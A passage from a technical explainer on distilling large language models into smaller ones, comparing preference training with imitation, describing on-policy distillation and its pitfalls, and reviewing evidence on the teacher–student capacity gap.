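The student moves from 40 to 50, still 30 places short of the teacher. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.025 would in theory move it to 80. But only about 30 of the student's million actions in the dataset rank that high. With so few examples, the reward model would be unreliable on the actions the new policy would choose most often, and the policy would exploit its errors.

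If the student's samples included enough actions above the 80th percentile, feedback could make it better than the teacher, which imitation could not do because the student would have only the teacher's choices to learn from.

However, the bandit simulation does not quite match the main experiments. Both actions in each simulated pair came from the student, while the real pairs included an answer from the teacher. When GPT-4 was the teacher, every pair contained a good answer and preference training still added little, so a shortage of good answers can't fully explain the small gain.

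### How far the result extends

Sharma and colleagues limit their claim to AI feedback. Preference training with human labels has a well-documented advantage over imitating human answers. They suggest human labels help because someone paid to write thousands of answers may lack the time, knowledge or motivation to write detailed ones, but may still prefer a detailed answer when shown one. A large model can write one straight away. They also expect AI feedback to do better if the pairs contain a wider range of good answers and the labels are accurate.

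It is unclear how much the result depends on using the same model as critic and evaluator. The researchers reasoned that this should favour AI feedback, which trains the student directly on the evaluator's preferences. But in the most important comparison GPT-4 was also the teacher, so it was judging answers from a student trained to imitate it. If models favour answers that resemble their own, imitation had an advantage too, and a student that had picked up GPT-4's style but not its knowledge might still have scored well. Human ratings would have helped to settle this, but the study used only AlpacaEval.

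Sharma and colleagues also tuned the two methods unevenly, trying three learning rates (the size of each training update) for imitation but only one for DPO. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) show in *Tülu 3* how much such settings can matter. They trained one early student on the same preference data 11 times, varying the algorithm and its settings. The student's average benchmark score was 55.7 before this training and between 46.8 and 57.3 after it, and only two runs improved it. The best run used a version of DPO that corrects for answer length and went through the data once. With three passes and otherwise the same settings, the score was 53.4. Trying only one learning rate for DPO could easily have hidden some of its benefit in Sharma and colleagues' study.

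### What current open recipes take from larger models

Later open recipes have much stronger demonstrations than the GPT-3.5 answers in ShareGPT, and their developers have kept preference training anyway.

| Model | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Average score before and after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | GPT-4o, GPT-4, other models and people | Answers from many models, mostly judged by GPT-4o | 60.6 → 64.7 |
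| Olmo 3 Think, 7B | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B's answer preferred to Qwen3-0.6B's | 70.1 → 72.7 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 7B (development version) | GPT-4.1 and other models | Qwen3 pairs as above, plus pairs judged by GPT-4.1 | 51.9 → 60.4 |
| SmolLM3, 3B | DeepSeek R1, Qwen3-32B and other models | Tülu 3's pairs, plus Qwen3 pairs as above | Gains in mathematics, coding, chat and other areas |

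The averages cover different tests, so they show the change within each model and can't be compared between models. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The AI newsletter Interconnects describes both recipes as distilled from a range of leading open and closed models.

Larger models also helped select the demonstrations. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each Python problem, and Ettinger and colleagues kept only those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

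Hugging Face's small model *SmolLM3* (2025) depended on several larger models for its training data. Before fine-tuning, it made four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning data, some of it written by DeepSeek R1. Few existing datasets had worked-out reasoning for everyday conversation or for languages other than English, so the developers had Qwen3-32B write some. They also trained the model on GPT-4o's judgements, which they got by reusing Tülu 3's preference data rather than by querying GPT-4o themselves.

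For the Qwen3 pairs, the developers use no critic and simply label the larger model's answer as better, as Prignano and colleagues did for Limite 1B. The larger model supplies an answer, as it would for imitation, and the smaller one supplies another to compare it with.

### Preference training after strong demonstrations

Tülu 3 is close to the case in which Sharma and colleagues found little benefit, since GPT-4o wrote many of the demonstrations and judged most of the pairs. Preference training still raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score by about four points and the 70-billion-parameter model's by 3.6. The smaller model's score on a later version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length rose from 12.4 to 33.5, which accounts for 1.8 of the four points. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 31.5 to 42.0, but its coding scores fell slightly.

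These results don't refute the earlier study. The preference stage used more than 270,000 pairs, some for prompts the student had not seen. Lambert and colleagues did not train a comparison model to imitate GPT-4o's answers to the same prompts. Many of the original demonstrations also came from people or from models other than GPT-4o, so the critic may still have been better than the average teacher.

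Ettinger and colleagues did run that kind of comparison. They took a development version of Olmo 3 Think with 7 billion parameters, which had already learned from demonstrations, and trained it further in two ways:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 70.3 |
| Further imitation of Qwen3-32B's answers | 64.5 |
| DPO on the same answers, each paired with one from Qwen3-0.6B | 72.9 |

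Training the student to imitate the answers made it worse on all ten benchmarks, while training it to prefer the same answers to bad ones raised its average score. This is the opposite of what Sharma and colleagues found, and it is surprising because Qwen3-32B scored 83.2 on the same tests, far above the student. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that its answers were still weaker than the demonstrations the student had already learned from. The filtering may be part of the reason, since it removed many of the teachers' failed attempts from the demonstrations, while the preferred answers in the DPO pairs were not checked for correctness.

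The difference between the losses helps explain how the same answers could hurt in imitation but help in DPO. Imitation trains the student to reproduce everything in an answer, including any step it would have handled better itself. DPO depends on the contrast between two answers, so features they share have much less effect. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a similar split for Qwen3-8B, using preferred answers from a model half its size. Imitating those answers lowered its average score from 50.7 to 48.5, while preference training on the pairs that contained them raised it. This kind of preference training is called delta learning, after *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), and it can work even when both answers in a pair are weak.

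The two findings may describe students at different stages of training. Those in the earlier study began as pretrained models and saw at most 46,000 demonstrations, so they had a lot to gain from copying GPT-4. Olmo 3 Think had already learned from about 2.3 million demonstrations. Further imitation may have taught it little, but it could still learn from a comparison which of two approaches to favour.

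### What makes a useful pair

A clear difference between the preferred and rejected answers seems to matter more than the quality of the judge. For Olmo 3 Instruct, Ettinger and colleagues first tried to improve an older preference dataset by replacing the judge, GPT-4o, with GPT-4.1 and using newer models to write the answers. The student trained on the new dataset scored 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old one. The team concluded that the new models were all so good that the preferred and rejected answers barely differed. Including some answers from weak models in every set raised the score to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. The Qwen3 pairs, which used no judge, gave 57.6. Combining them with the judged pairs gave 60.4, so GPT-4.1's judgements added something that the difference in model size did not.

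The quality of the answers still matters. Lambert and colleagues found that their new preference data beat an older public dataset by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter student and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. They suggest that most answers in the older dataset came from models weaker than the larger student. They also got better results when the student itself wrote some of the answers, although the swap between Llama and Mistral had suggested that the source makes little difference.

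A large contrast can also teach the student to be long-winded, because bigger models tend to write longer answers. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the preferred answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The student's mathematics scores fell at first, but after reinforcement learning it ended up better than a version trained without the limit.

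Preference training had other drawbacks. Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 93.1 to 87.2 on safety tests, and Olmo 3 Think became slightly worse at following precise instructions. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users after this stage. The rate was lower after training on only the GPT-judged pairs than after training on only the Qwen3 pairs.

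### Where the larger model comes in next

Both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 finish with reinforcement learning, which relies less on a teacher because programs can check many of the answers. In a comparison with one run per setup, Olmo 3 Think's 7-billion-parameter version scored 70.1 after training on demonstrations alone. Adding reinforcement learning raised the score to 71.9, adding preference training raised it to 72.7, and preference training followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. For open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer, the final stage still used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to score each response.

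Interconnects describes a further change in 2026. Developers now train several specialist models, each by imitation and then reinforcement learning in its own field, and use them all to teach a single student. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teachers score each token. Preference training, by contrast, gives the student only one judgement per pair of answers.

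## Token-by-token supervision by the teacher

Imitation also gives the student feedback on every token, but only on text the teacher wrote. Researchers call this off-policy distillation because the training text comes from a policy other than the student's.

### Mistakes the teacher never makes

A student that copies a teacher's solutions to long mathematics problems mostly sees correct lines following correct lines. If it makes a mistake on the third line of its own solution, it has not been trained to continue from there, and further mistakes become more likely. Researchers usually call this mismatch exposure bias. *KDRL* (2025), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, describes it as especially severe for reasoning models because their answers are long.

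The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. Suppose a task has $H$ steps and the learner departs from the expert with probability $\epsilon$ at each one. In the worst case it never gets back on track, so a mistake at step $t$ spoils everything after it. The expected loss is then roughly

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H-t) \approx \frac{\epsilon H^2}{2}$$

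This grows with the square of the length, up to a ceiling of $H$. With an error rate of 0.1%, a student that never recovers from an error would spoil on average about 5 tokens of a 100-token answer and about 370 tokens of a 1,000-token answer. (The second figure is below the formula's 500 because the formula counts some spoiled tokens more than once.) A student that recovered immediately would spoil on average 0.1 tokens of the shorter answer and 1 token of the longer one.

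*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner gets into, and the learner retrains on those labels and repeats the process. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that for some problems no algorithm can avoid the squared growth, even if the learner can consult the expert as it goes. Training on the student's own text should therefore help most where mistakes can be repaired, as when a student can correct an arithmetic error by redoing the line.

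### How on-policy distillation works

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. The simplest version repeats four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote.
3. Each token receives a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
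4. An update makes tokens with positive scores more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

Let $q_t$ be the probability the teacher gives to the student's token at position $t$, and $p_t$ the probability the student gave it, both based on the prompt and the tokens before it. The token's score is

$$A_t = \log q_t - \log p_t$$

In the earlier question about bleach and vinegar, the teacher gave "No", "Never" and "Yes" probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the student gave them 0.50, 0.10 and 0.40. If the student writes "Yes", the score is $\log(0.02/0.40)$, or about −3.0. The scores for "No" and "Never" are 0.59 and −0.22. The average score, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.93, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. Raising the average score therefore reduces the divergence.

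An early token also affects the scores of later ones, but most implementations ignore that effect and give each token only its own score. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, show that this biases the update but makes it much less noisy. Its worst-case variance grows with the square of the answer's length, compared with the fourth power when each token also gets credit for later scores.

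*On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in October 2025, shows how a teacher scored each token of a student's answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The correct answer is zero because the ice melts, but the 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning. It did not penalise the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it. Reinforcement learning on correct answers would have given the whole attempt one low score without locating the error.

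The teacher doesn't have to write anything, so it can score a complete answer in a single pass. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, which rules out closed models whose providers don't share them.

### Covering every option or committing to one

The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher. Suppose that, for the bleach question, a different teacher divides nearly all its probability between "No" and "Never". As a crude model of limited capacity, suppose also that the student can learn only two patterns: an even spread over the three words, or near-certainty about one of them. (A real student could match three probabilities on a single prompt, but the same parameters have to serve every other prompt too.)

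| | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | | |
| Student that spreads | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Student that commits | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL favours the student that spreads. It weights each word by the teacher's probability, so the student that commits pays heavily for neglecting "Never":

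$$0.495 \times \log\frac{0.495}{0.010} \approx 1.93$$

Reverse KL weights each word by the student's probability. It favours commitment, because the student that spreads pays for saying "Yes" a third of the time:

$$0.333 \times \log\frac{0.333}{0.010} \approx 1.17$$

For a safety question, losing "Never" as an answer matters much less than almost never saying "Yes". For creative writing, the loss of variety could matter more. The benefit of committing to one option also depends on how good the student's chosen option is.

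Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) illustrate the same effect in *MiniLLM* by fitting one bell curve to a distribution with multiple peaks. Forward KL stretches the curve across the peaks and the nearly empty space between them, while reverse KL places it on a major peak. They argue that this problem arises constantly in small language models, because open-ended text has far more good continuations than a small model can represent.

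A developer can choose the direction of the KL divergence separately from the source of the text. Ordinary imitation uses forward KL on the teacher's text, but forward KL also works on the student's own text if the teacher supplies its token probabilities for that text.

### The first language-model experiments

*On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) introduced generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), which lets users adjust both the share of training text that comes from the student and the divergence. The teacher was a 3-billion-parameter T5, an early Google model, and the students had 77 to 800 million parameters. All the students had already learned the task by imitation, because a teacher's scores are of little use when the student writes gibberish.

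In summarisation, translation and school arithmetic, training students on their own text improved them about twice as much as the older distillation methods did. It also needed less data. In summarisation, the smallest student did better when trained this way on 5% of the articles, without reference summaries, than with ordinary distillation on the full dataset. The best divergence depended on the task, and moving towards reverse KL made the summaries less varied.

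MiniLLM trained students to follow instructions, using reverse KL throughout. The largest teachers had 13 billion parameters, and the students had between 120 million and 7 billion. The students outperformed conventionally distilled ones on all five test sets, but the training needed several corrections. Gu and colleagues credited each token with the scores of the tokens after it, which favoured short answers and could lead the student to write nothing, so they adjusted for length. Small students also learned to repeat phrases, because the teacher gave repetition high scores. To discourage this, the researchers mixed the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling with a weight of 20%.

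### Cost and accuracy in newer models

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes the method's use in a major model family. Alibaba's six smaller models first imitated larger models' answers, both with and without written reasoning. They then wrote their own answers and learned to match the token probabilities of a 32- or 235-billion-parameter teacher. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) reports that Alibaba used the same two phases for small models that also handle images.

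Alibaba's researchers compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning by using each to continue training an 8-billion-parameter model after the imitation phase, with only mathematics and code problems. Distillation took 1,800 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour), compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. The distilled model also scored higher on all six tests. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose from 42.0 to 60.3 with distillation and to 52.9 with reinforcement learning. The GPU hours cover only the final stage and exclude training the teacher.

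The researchers also argue that distillation widened the range of problems the student could solve. Before either kind of training, the student solved 90.0% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning left that figure unchanged, while distillation raised it to 93.3%. However, AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is one problem.

Thinking Machines Lab set out to replicate the result. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training to imitate solutions to 400,000 problems. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that imitation alone would have needed about two million problems to reach 70%, and that distillation used between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation. The estimate of a thirtieth includes the computation the teacher would need to write the demonstrations,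 which a developer can avoid by using a public dataset. Both fractions depend on extrapolating the imitation results from 400,000 problems to two million.

In this replication, the teacher and student were the same size. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, a finished assistant, and the student started from the pretrained version of the same 8-billion-parameter model. According to a note in the post, the team used Qwen3-8B because it worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, although the cost estimates are based on the larger model.

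*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) reduces computation further by removing the teacher from the training loop. After imitation, the student writes one answer to each prompt. The teacher scores these answers once, and training reuses the stored probabilities. The answers are no longer strictly on-policy after the first update, but the student changes so little during this training that they remain a good approximation.

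The 8-billion-parameter student needed 30 GPU hours instead of 120. Writing the answers took 10 hours, scoring them took 4 and training took 16. These totals exclude the imitation stage.

| Study and training method | AIME 2024 score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3 Technical Report*: imitation only | 55.0% | not reported |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |
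| Wu and colleagues: imitation only | 63.7% | not reported |
| With standard on-policy distillation | 68.5% | 120 |
| With stored teacher scores | 69.9% | 30 |

The two studies used different starting models and training data, so the resources they used are not directly comparable. In the second study, the stored scores gave slightly better results than a live teacher in mathematics and code. The method also worked for a 30-billion-parameter student with a teacher of the same size, whereas standard on-policy distillation could not fit both models into the memory of an eight-chip machine.

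### Large teachers and same-size specialists

By 2026, on-policy distillation was common in training leading models, but often for a different purpose from Qwen3's. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes between compressing a large model into a small one and merging several specialist models.

Qwen3 is the main example of the first use. *Learning beyond Teacher* tests the same arrangement in mathematics, with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and students of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Google's Gemma 3 also learned from a large teacher after pretraining. DeepSeek used its large R1 reasoning model to teach small models too, but they learned only by imitating its text.

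In reinforcement learning, skills from one stage tend to fade during the next, and merging specialists into a single student addresses this problem. Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V4, MiMo-V2-Flash and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra as examples, the last with more than ten specialists. GLM-5 uses earlier versions of itself as teachers to recover abilities lost during training. These teachers are usually the same size as the student and share its origins. Each is stronger in its own area because of extra training, so the success of these models is little evidence about whether a small student can learn from a much larger one.

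### Scores that mislead the student

Token scores can be a poor guide even when the teacher is capable, partly because most of them are negative. The student tends to write tokens that it considers more probable than the teacher does. Fu and colleagues observed this imbalance in the first step of training a 7-billion-parameter student. The few tokens with positive scores had a disproportionate influence, and some were filler words that contributed little to the answer.

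A negative score also discourages one token without showing the student a better one. In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with two teachers. Training was stable with a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family, but with a 30-billion-parameter teacher from another family, the student's results got worse within about 100 steps and its answers kept getting longer.

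To solve this, they trained the student towards the teacher's most likely next token at each point in the student's own text, a form of forward KL, and combined this with reinforcement learning on correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter student averaged 45.6 on mathematics tests after this training, compared with 25.7 after ordinary on-policy distillation. But reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 43.4, so the teacher's guidance accounts for little of the improvement. Using more of the teacher's probabilities was not consistently better than using its top token alone.

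Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, explain why ordinary updates have trouble introducing new behaviour. In a simplified model with a single token position, if the student gives the token it wrote a probability $p$, a small update changes that probability roughly in proportion to

$$|A_t|\;p\,(1-p)^2$$

For the same score, a token's probability changes about 150 times less if it starts at 0.001 than if it starts at 0.3. The student also writes the unlikely token far less often, so it gets few chances to learn that the teacher gives that token a higher probability. Imitation avoids this problem because the teacher's text contains the token whether or not the student would have written it.

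The teacher's scores can also become unreliable when the student's text is unlike anything the teacher would write. Fu and colleagues give the example of a student stuck in a loop. Once a passage has repeated several times, the teacher gives another repetition a high probability, so the student receives almost no penalty. MiniLLM reported the same problem in 2023. Thinking Machines Lab describes reverse KL as "unhackable", because a low value always means that the teacher gives the text a high probability. But as the loops show, a token can be likely given the text before it and still make the answer worse.

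Some penalties come from differences in how the two models split text into tokens, rather than from the content. For example, both models may use the same marker to open the reasoning, and write it as three tokens, but split it at different points. The teacher then gives the student's first token a low probability.

Fu and colleagues tried ignoring such special tokens. Ordinary on-policy distillation had raised the student's average on five mathematics tests from 28.2 to 36.4, and with this change the average reached 40.7. It was 41.7 when they instead compared the two models' probabilities across the teacher's most likely tokens and made the student avoid very improbable words in its answers. The teacher averaged 56.0. These differences are less certain than they look, because most of the gain from ignoring special tokens came from five extra correct answers on AIME 2024.

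A mismatch in how the student and teacher end an answer can do more damage. Zhang and colleagues studied a pair that used different end markers. Training made the student less likely to use its own marker but didn't teach it to use the teacher's, so it kept writing and began to repeat itself. Its agreement with the teacher stayed high throughout. In one batch, an end marker accounted for 32% of the influence that 200 sampled tokens had on one another's updates.

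### When learning stalls

In other cases, the student stops getting closer to the teacher. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) compared five larger teachers with two that were copies of the student trained further with reinforcement learning. After 200 updates, the reverse KL divergence had fallen by an average of 25.1% with the larger teachers and 96.2% with the copies. The students closed between 13.0% and 47.5% of the accuracy gap to the larger teachers, and more than 70% of the gap to the copies.

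A stalled student may still have learned a lot. A larger teacher with extra training in mathematics produced the study's largest improvement, 22.8 percentage points, while the copies produced gains of 7.7 and 12.0 points. The runs were also short, using 12,800 answers each, whereas Thinking Machines Lab used roughly 300,000. However, sampling eight answers per prompt made little difference in the one setting where Zhao and colleagues tried it.

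They do not know why learning stalled. The gradient, which determines the direction and size of each update, appeared to shrink early while most of the disagreement remained. Imitating the teacher first did not help in the two cases they tested. Final accuracies were 40.2% and 22.6%, compared with 42.7% and 22.7% without it. Zhang and colleagues did find imitation a good starting point in their experiments, because it makes the teacher's preferred tokens more likely to appear in the student's text. They also raised average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points over ordinary on-policy distillation by switching to forward KL wherever the student gave those tokens too little probability.

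If a developer does begin with imitation, the choice of teacher for that stage affects the next one. Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student with every combination of two 32-billion-parameter teachers:

| Teacher for imitation | Scores from Qwen3-32B | Scores from QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 68.5% | 64.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.0% | 66.5% |

The figures are AIME 2024 results with a live teacher. Using the same teacher for demonstrations and scoring was better in both cases. Changing teachers did more harm when the scores were stored in advance, lowering results by up to about seven points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the updates that grows with the difference between the teachers' probabilities. Developers often overlook the issue because they choose a demonstration dataset for its quality, without considering which model will score the student later.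 Thinking Machines Lab switched from QwQ-32B's demonstrations to a Qwen3 teacher and still reached 70%.

### Evidence on behaviour and safety

Most of these results concern mathematics and code. There is less evidence about the behaviour that alignment is meant to produce.

Instruction following is the best-studied example. Besides MiniLLM's results, Agarwal and colleagues found that reverse KL worked much better than forward KL when they trained a small student on a large collection of instructions. They suspect reverse KL helps the student focus on the main point of a request. The gains over other distillation methods were only one to two percentage points on two sets of unfamiliar tasks.

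Thinking Machines Lab used the method to restore behaviour that a model had lost. Qwen3-8B followed 85% of the instructions in a standard test, but only 79% after further training on a mixture of company documents and chat. The researchers then used the original model to score the altered one's answers to ordinary chat prompts. This raised instruction-following to 83% and the model's score on questions about the documents from 36% to 41%. A developer could try the same repair on safety behaviour weakened by fine-tuning, but this experiment didn't test that. The teacher was also an earlier version of the student, so the result doesn't show that a small model can acquire such behaviour from a much larger one.

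Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether they could make summaries more factually consistent by combining distillation with a reward from another model that judged whether the article supported the summary. The student's summaries became more consistent with the articles than those of its teacher, which was 12 times larger. The improvement over the teacher depended on the separate reward, since distillation alone does not train the student to avoid claims the teacher made up. Giving distillation more weight made the summaries closer to the human-written references but reduced the gain in consistency.

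Alibaba's comparison with reinforcement learning did not cover safety. The finished small Qwen3 models score well on tests of instruction-following and human preference, but those scores reflect the whole training process and don't isolate the contribution of on-policy distillation.

Researchers have begun to measure refusals in this kind of training. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a study of distillation objectives, uses a judge that counts a response as a refusal only if it explicitly declines the request, so a vague or useless reply counts as an answer. This measures whether a student has learned to refuse, but a safety test would also need to check whether its other responses are harmful and whether it refuses reasonable requests.

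## When a stronger teacher produces a worse student

A student sometimes learns less from a very capable teacher than from a moderately capable one. Researchers call this the capacity gap, which suggests that the student is too small to represent what the teacher does. There are two other possible explanations. The teacher's text may be so unlike the student's own that the student struggles to learn from it, even with enough parameters. Or the teacher may score higher but have nothing new to teach the student, for example because both models learned from the same data.

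The remedy depends on the cause. If the student is too small, it needs simpler answers, which a smaller teacher may supply. If the teacher's text is unfamiliar to the student, the developer can prepare the student first or look for a teacher of any size whose style is closer to the student's. If the teacher has nothing new to offer, it needs further training before it can help.

### Ten students and four sets of solutions

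Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students to imitate solutions to problems from the 7,500 in the MATH training set. All ten were finished assistants from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. To test the effect of teacher size, the researchers compared solutions from Qwen models with 3 and 72 billion parameters. To test the effect of reasoning length, they used two 32-billion-parameter models, one that wrote short solutions and one, QwQ-32B-Preview, that wrote long ones in which it often reconsidered its approach. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests:

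| Student | Short solutions | Long solutions | 3B teacher | 72B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 19.5 | 14.8 | 20.4 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 43.4 | 40.3 | 39.4 | 39.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 54.3 | 59.2 | 49.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 59.3 | 73.0 | 53.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama 1B | 19.5 | 15.8 | 18.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3B | 33.1 | 32.5 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
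| Llama 8B | 31.5 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama 70B | 54.3 | 58.2 | 53.3 | 57.6 |

Every student with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and every larger one did better with long solutions. The results for teacher size are less clear. The smallest Qwen student scored 20.4 with the 3-billion-parameter teacher and 16.9 with the 72-billion-parameter one, while the 7-billion-parameter student scored 42.3 and 48.9. But the small teacher was better for only three of the ten students, and by only 0.8 points for one of them. One of the five tests has just 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points.

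Size alone doesn't explain these results, because the teachers that wrote the short and long solutions had the same number of parameters. The gap was also smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter student that specialised in mathematics than for a general model of the same size, so a lack of mathematical knowledge may be part of the problem. Li and colleagues found that training most changed the likelihood of words such as "wait" and "But". These are matters of style, which fits the idea that unfamiliar text causes some of the difficulty. In one example, a student trained on long solutions repeated itself without ever stopping.

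To fix this, they mixed the two kinds of solution, with one long solution for every four short ones. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student then scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone, and its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, down from 3,385 after training only on long solutions. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8, about six points more than using either teacher alone. More than half of the improvement over using the large teacher alone came from six extra correct answers on the two smallest tests.

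### Students that got worse

Li and colleagues compared the trained students with one another, but not with the same models before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) added that comparison for the Qwen students, using the published data and code. In most cases, training had made the student worse, whichever teacher it learned from, so the better teacher may just be the one that does less damage. The students had already been trained extensively in mathematics, and imitating a few thousand more solutions may have undone some of that training.

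The same problem affects the evidence for mixing. The runs on mixed data used larger batches, so they updated the student's parameters only a tenth as often. When Kajitsuka and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter student on the large teacher's solutions alone, with equally few updates, it did at least as well as with the mixture. They did not repeat this check on the 3-billion-parameter student, for which the original study reported the benefit of mixing, but fewer updates could explain much of that result too.

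They also objected to how the original study selected its data. It kept only the problems that both teachers in a comparison solved correctly, which left 4,539 problems for comparing teacher sizes and 5,383 for comparing reasoning lengths. This is a sensible way to compare solution quality, but a developer would normally use every correct solution a teacher produced, and a stronger teacher produces more of them.

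### A test closer to practice

Kajitsuka and colleagues therefore ran a new test using BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles. To leave the students plenty to learn, they chose 15 tasks on which the teachers outscored the untrained students by more than 30 percentage points on average. The students had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers first compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, then compared the same short and long reasoners as before. They kept all of each teacher's correct solutions.

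The researchers counted a capacity gap if the less capable teacher was better for the smallest students and its advantage shrank or reversed as the students got larger. Among the tasks where training consistently helped, they found this pattern in 8 of 11 when comparing teacher sizes, but in only 2 of 10 when comparing reasoning lengths. One clear case was a task about working out when something happened from a person's daily schedule. The smallest student scored 78% with the 14-billion-parameter teacher and 62% with the larger one, while the 7-billion-parameter student scored 100% and 99% with the same teachers.

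When one teacher was much better at a task, its students usually did at least as well as the other teacher's. The largest difference was in Dyck Languages, a task that involves supplying missing closing brackets. The 72-billion-parameter teacher solved 61% of the problems, compared with 32% for the 14-billion-parameter teacher. Their 1.5-billion-parameter students scored 49% and 14%, respectively.

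Most of this advantage came from the number of solutions. The larger teacher contributed 90 correct solutions for Dyck Languages, and the smaller one contributed 49. When the researchers used only the problems that both teachers had solved correctly, the average difference between their students fell from 18.5 points to about 3. Across all 15 tasks, the same restriction put the smaller teacher's students slightly ahead, averaging 65.7 against 64.3. On the same problems, therefore, the larger teacher's explanations were no more useful than the smaller one's.

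Averaging the published scores over all 15 tasks shows which students had trouble with the stronger teacher:

| Student | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| 1.5B | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| 3B | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| 7B | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Only the smallest student did worse with the larger teacher. The students with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did better with it, but nearly all of that gain came from one task, Dyck Languages, so the two teachers were about equally good on the other tasks. Long reasoning helped even the smallest student, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found in mathematics.

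Most of these results come from single training runs, with about 100 test problems per task. The researchers repeated four tasks three times each and found no reliable capacity gap, but none of those four had shown one initially. It is therefore uncertain how many of the eight cases would replicate.

### The capacity gap in pretraining

A difference in the amount of data can't explain a capacity gap in pretraining, where every teacher supplies token probabilities for the same text. Lu and Liu used their 24 teachers to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens. The student learned partly from the text itself and partly from the teacher:

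$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The first loss is ordinary next-token prediction, the second is the forward KL divergence from the teacher, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second. The researchers tried six values of $\alpha$ for each teacher and reported the best.

A teacher of the student's own size, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved the student's results on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3% compared with ordinary pretraining. An 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on the same amount of text improved them by only 2.8%. These are relative gains on an average accuracy of about 40%, so the two students differ by roughly 0.6 percentage points. The benchmark results were also noisy, and the researchers chose the best $\alpha$ using the same results they reported.

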